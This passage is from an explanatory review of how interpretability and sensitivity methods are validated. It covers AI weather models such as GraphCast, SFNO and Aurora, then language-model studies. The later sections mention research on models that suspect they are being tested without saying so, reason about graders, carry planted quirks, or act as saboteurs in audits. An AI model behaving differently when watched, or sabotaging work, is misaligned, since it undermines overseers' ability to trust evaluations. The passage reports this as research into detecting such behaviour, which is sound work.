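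All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12 percent after 100 steps. The researchers then computed how a small region's average temperature 20 steps ahead depended on earlier temperature and flow.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Error of its sensitivities | Cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
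| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

The error is the size of the difference between the two maps divided by the size of the adjoint's map. A map of zeros would therefore score 1, and three of the four networks did worse. The second-best forecaster, Swin Transformer, broke a continuous band of sensitivity into patches of opposite sign.

Chen and colleagues also checked each gradient against the network it came from. They used the gradient to predict how a change in the starting state would alter the network's forecast, then made the change and ran the network. The predictions closely matched the results for all four networks. The gradients were therefore good explanations of the networks, and the disagreement with the adjoint came from what three of the networks had learned. Such errors matter in practice because forecasters estimate uncertainty by running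 a model from many slightly different starting states. A network that responds wrongly to those differences will produce a wrong uncertainty estimate even if its main forecast is accurate.

The researchers hypothesize that the networks' designs explain the ranking, but the four networks also differ in size and in how their training proceeded.

### Sensitivities of real weather models

The real atmosphere didn't come from a simulator, so no adjoint can match it exactly. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared an AI weather model called SFNO with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. For Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in 2010, they asked which conditions most affected the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later.

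The two maps were very similar, both showing a narrow band of moisture stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal and an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind. Changing SFNO's starting state in the direction of its sensitivities strengthened the forecast winds, and the opposite change weakened them. SFNO also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere. The researchers know of no physical reason for this and suspect that SFNO had learned a spurious correlation.

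They call the comparison purely qualitative, because the two models started from different data and used different grids, variables and definitions of wind energy. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, though it made up only 0.01 percent of the samples. The results therefore show that SFNO responded much as a physical model would in one storm, but they don't provide a score to compare with another network's.

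Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got less encouraging results from GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. They disturbed the wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the disturbance for six hours. It moved downstream in the physics-based model MPAS-A, but in GraphCast only part of it did, and a strong response remained at the original point. That remaining response looks unphysical, because a jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 kilometres in six hours.

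They also traced the temperature at that point back to earlier conditions. MPAS-A's adjoint showed that it depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, whereas GraphCast's gradient showed that it depended only on the temperature at the point itself. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A. NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation, had more realistic upstream patterns but noise at several heights.

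A programming error can't easily explain these differences. In one check on GraphCast, two calculations that should give the same number agreed to 15 digits. But the reference, MPAS-A's adjoint, leaves out convection and radiation, while GraphCast's gradient includes their effects as far as the network has learned them. This omission could explain part of the difference in humidity. It less easily explains the response that stayed in place, especially since the researchers chose some cases to minimise the influence of the missing processes.

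The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They examined different networks, and a target averaged over the Bay of Biscay may hide local noise that a single-point target exposes. As with the gradients in the Lorenz-63 test, both comparisons test the network's physics rather than the explanation method. Higgs and colleagues treat physical adjoints as an independent benchmark, but the independence is incomplete. SFNO and GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. If ERA5's model and the reference model share a mistake, a network could learn it and match the reference for that reason, as in a fraternal twin experiment.

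Baño-Medina and colleagues also hope to use AI gradients at lead times beyond the few days for which adjoints work, since the network is not a linear approximation. Chen and colleagues are rightly more cautious. The gradient of any function describes only its response to very small changes, so its usefulness for larger changes at long lead times needs a separate test.

### When no physical reference exists

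Chen and colleagues then examined a network that predicts El Niño up to 24 months ahead. They had no adjoint for it, so they used three other checks. Leaving out any one of 11 El Niño events did not change the main structure of the average sensitivities. The gradients correctly predicted how the network would respond to changes in sea temperature and wind. The patterns also fitted known mechanisms, such as the feedback in which a warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds and so warms further.

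In their own experiment with the fluid, all four networks passed the second check, including the three with badly wrong sensitivities, because it compares a network's gradient with the same network's behaviour. Passing it is therefore little evidence that a network has the physics right. The first check rules out dependence on a single unusual event, but a network could make the same mistake in all eleven events. Only the third check uses knowledge from outside the network, and it relies on experts recognising a sensible pattern, so Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation.

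In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) relied on a deletion test. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the inputs that mattered to the weather model Aurora during the Great Storm of 1987. Masking the top 1 percent of pixels in a region around the North Atlantic changed the forecast 3.31 times as much as masking random pixels. But random pixels are a weak comparison because most of them presumably lie away from the storm. Masking the storm itself, without any attribution method, might have changed the forecast just as much.

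### Cyclones inside GraphCast

Researchers can also compare a weather model's internal activations with weather records. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's activations in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. GraphCast has 16 processing layers and stores 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on the globe. The main autoencoder was trained on the eighth layer and had 4,096 latents, with at most 32 active at each point.

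Each latent was compared with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and the best match had an F1 score of 0.48. That is impressive given that only about one point in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone. The best single number among the 512 in GraphCast's own activations scored 0.01. A classifier that combined all 512 would be a stronger baseline, given how well such classifiers did on synthetic activations.

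A latent that follows cyclones may have no effect on the forecast. To test this, the researchers multiplied the latent's activation by a fixed factor at every six-hour step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Larger factors made the storm stronger and smaller ones made it weaker, while its path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase, 50 percent, produced a physically impossible runaway storm. Other cyclones responded similarly.

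They also tested whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a mature cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards approximately balances the forces that push it outwards:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed at which air circles the eye, and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. After moderate changes to the latent, the wind speeds calculated from the pressure field still closely matched the forecast winds. This match would be surprising if the latent controlled wind alone, so it shows that the latent changes wind and pressure together.

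But MacMillan and Ouellette also raise the possibility that later layers repair an unnatural change. The balance would then come from the rest of GraphCast and be weak evidence about the latent. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of two AI weather models that found notable departures from the balance, particularly near storm centres. Changing other latents that are active in the same storm would help show how specific the effect is to this latent.

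A copy of GraphCast with random weights served as a control. Its latents also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data contain them, so finding a seasonal latent is no evidence that GraphCast learned about seasons. The trained network's latents looked much more like weather patterns, while the random copy's latents mainly responded to fixed regions.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether the cyclone result depended on one autoencoder in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026). They trained five autoencoders on each of the 16 layers, with different random starting weights, and compared the latents with official records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. For the eighth layer, the best latent in their main autoencoder had a median F1 of 0.512 for overlap with cyclones. This was the highest of the five autoencoders, and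 the lowest was 0.345. In one autoencoder, the best latent scored only 0.027 higher than the second best. A single autoencoder can therefore make it seem that GraphCast has one distinct cyclone feature when another would spread the same information over several latents.

They also compared each layer's best latent with the cyclone's position at the time of the input and six hours later, the time GraphCast was forecasting. In the first seven layers, the latents matched the present position at least as well as the later one, but from the eighth layer on they matched the later one better. One would expect this if the network gradually turns a description of the present into a forecast.

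Liu and colleagues did not change any activations, and they say their results show that activations correspond to cyclones, not that GraphCast uses this information. Their results and the earlier intervention are good evidence that GraphCast's activations contain information about cyclones, and that changing them along one direction that carries such information can change a storm's forecast strength. Neither study shows how GraphCast computes the change. The records are an independent check on where cyclones were, but not on which variables the network uses or how many.

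### Predicting the effect of an altered prompt

Researchers can test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by changing the prompt and seeing how the model responds, although they have no physical equations or storm records to compare with. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method on explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. A correct explanation should help someone predict the model's response to an altered prompt.

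In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names had apparently misled the model, since the arithmetic was the same.

The researchers automated the search for such cases. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. One language model flagged unexpected behaviour, and an agent then tried 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. Another model judged how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

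They used the measured effects as the correct answers rather than these explanations, because an explanation can be convincing and still be incomplete. They counted a claim that a particular change matters as true if the change moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved it by at most 15, and they left out claims in between. With 30 answers to each prompt, chance differences have a standard deviation of at most about 13 points, so a change with no effect will very rarely reach the 50-point threshold by chance. The false claims were hard to dismiss because they came from ideas the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

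A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its latents, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences.

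None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still didn't improve. The agent did consider the tools' output, which sometimes led it to the right answer, but about as often misled it or lacked the relevant information.

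Most tool outputs mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but did not connect them. Among claims for which changing that part of the prompt did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases. The agent had to guess causes from concepts that appeared near each other.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools helped in earlier auditing games. A model with a planted quirk often has activations about something that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a natural behaviour depends on a phrase in the prompt, activations about that phrase are expected, so they don't stand out.

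However, an auditing game tests whether investigators can find a model's hidden behaviour, while this study tests whether an agent can predict if a given change would alter a known behaviour. The agent was hard to help because it could already infer a lot from the conversation. The researchers also had to exclude methods that change activations, such as steering and patching, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the agent must predict. The study is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, not against interpretability methods in general. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

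In a separate experiment, the researchers trained language models on such claims to predict the models' own behaviour. The trained models improved greatly and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 on claims from new investigations. But a model trained on the same data about a different model predicted that model equally well. The training apparently taught the models how the target model behaves, without giving them special access to their own activations.

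### Interpretability evidence about frontier models

Developers already use interpretability tools to assess their strongest models. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are Anthropic's published reports on the two models. Anthropic used the tools to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so, was reasoning about whoever would grade it, or had negative emotions it did not express. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, and Anthropic presents most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

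Changing the prompt is of limited help in finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Removing whatever made the prompt look artificial might mean changing the names, the files and the whole situation, and any of these changes could affect the behaviour for other reasons. Researchers could instead plant the answer by training a model to behave better whenever it sees signs of a test. They would then have to show that a tool had detected the model's suspicion and not just a trace of that narrow training.

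When an answer can't be checked, the best researchers can do may be to test a tool on questions of the same form that have measurable answers. Karvonen and colleagues offer their study as such a substitute, arguing that success would give some reason to trust a tool on questions nobody can check, and that failure is a bad sign. This argument holds only to the extent that both sets of questions depend on the same abilities. A tool might detect when a model represents its situation as a likely test, which could be a distinct state in the model's activations, and still fail to identify which parameter name caused a mistake.

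A common defence is that the tools need only suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped suggest a hypothesis. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool helped trace the problem to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. The researchers found that Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. So the tool was not needed to think of these hypotheses, though it might still have saved time or made the right one stand out. Four cases are also too few to show how often the tool suggests something nobody would have guessed.

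Some known-answer tests have used frontier-scale models, including one with saboteur versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That test's success came from reading transcripts and reports, so it supports that method of auditing but not tools that read activations.

### When a result carries over

Researchers usually learn more when a tool fails an easy planted test than when it passes. Suppose they initially give the tool a 50 percent chance of working on real models, and expect it to pass the test 95 percent of the time if it works on them and 80 percent of the time if it doesn't. A pass raises the chance that it works only to 54 percent, while a failure lowers it to 20 percent.

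This depends on the planted case being easier in every way that matters to the tool. Suppose instead that an artefact in the case makes working tools fail 40 percent of the time and other tools fail 60 percent of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that a tool works only from 50 to 40 percent. The very weak gradients of the InterpBench networks may be such an artefact for methods that rely on gradients, and the crowding of 3,200 features into 100 dimensions may be one for sparse autoencoders.

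To distinguish a real weakness from an artefact, researchers have to find out why the method failed. Sometimes the method's formula explains the failure. The regression in the pseudoproxy example underestimates past changes whenever the proxies are noisy, and LRP-α1β0 loses negative contributions in any network where signals partly cancel. Otherwise, researchers can change the property they suspect and keep the rest of the case the same. If a method recovers when the features are less crowded, for instance, its earlier failure is weak evidence that it would fail on models whose features are also less crowded.

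A method that works on a planted case will work on a real system only if the real system shares the properties the method relied on, though the two can differ in other ways.

| Success on a planted case | What the real system must share | Why that may not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients recovers an additive function | inputs that contribute separately | inputs often interact |
| A sparse autoencoder recovers planted directions | activations that are sparse sums of directions | some properties lie on circles or spirals |
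| ACDC finds a planted circuit | little effect from patching anything outside the circuit | other components may act as backups |
| An activation oracle names a planted quirk | activations about the quirk on unrelated text | natural behaviour may leave no such trace |

Researchers can sometimes measure the shared property directly, as Simon and colleagues did with the constant part of real activations. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on synthetic data alone, because the real measurements could have contradicted their explanation of dead latents.

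The user must also have whatever the tester had, such as the model from before fine-tuning, and must be asking the same question the test asked. Even a perfect score for locating a planted circuit would not show that a method can predict how a model will respond to a new prompt.

Language-model researchers can calibrate planted tests much as forecasters do, by asking the same question about planted and natural cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Potts that comes close to doing this. Its training method improved results by 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. For tools that read activations, a similar experiment could use a model trained to make a mistake whenever a certain phrase appears. An agent would predict the effect of removing the phrase, with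 and without each tool, and then do the same for natural mistakes in the original model. If a tool helped only with the planted mistakes, a difference in the questions asked could no longer explain why it had done better in auditing games.
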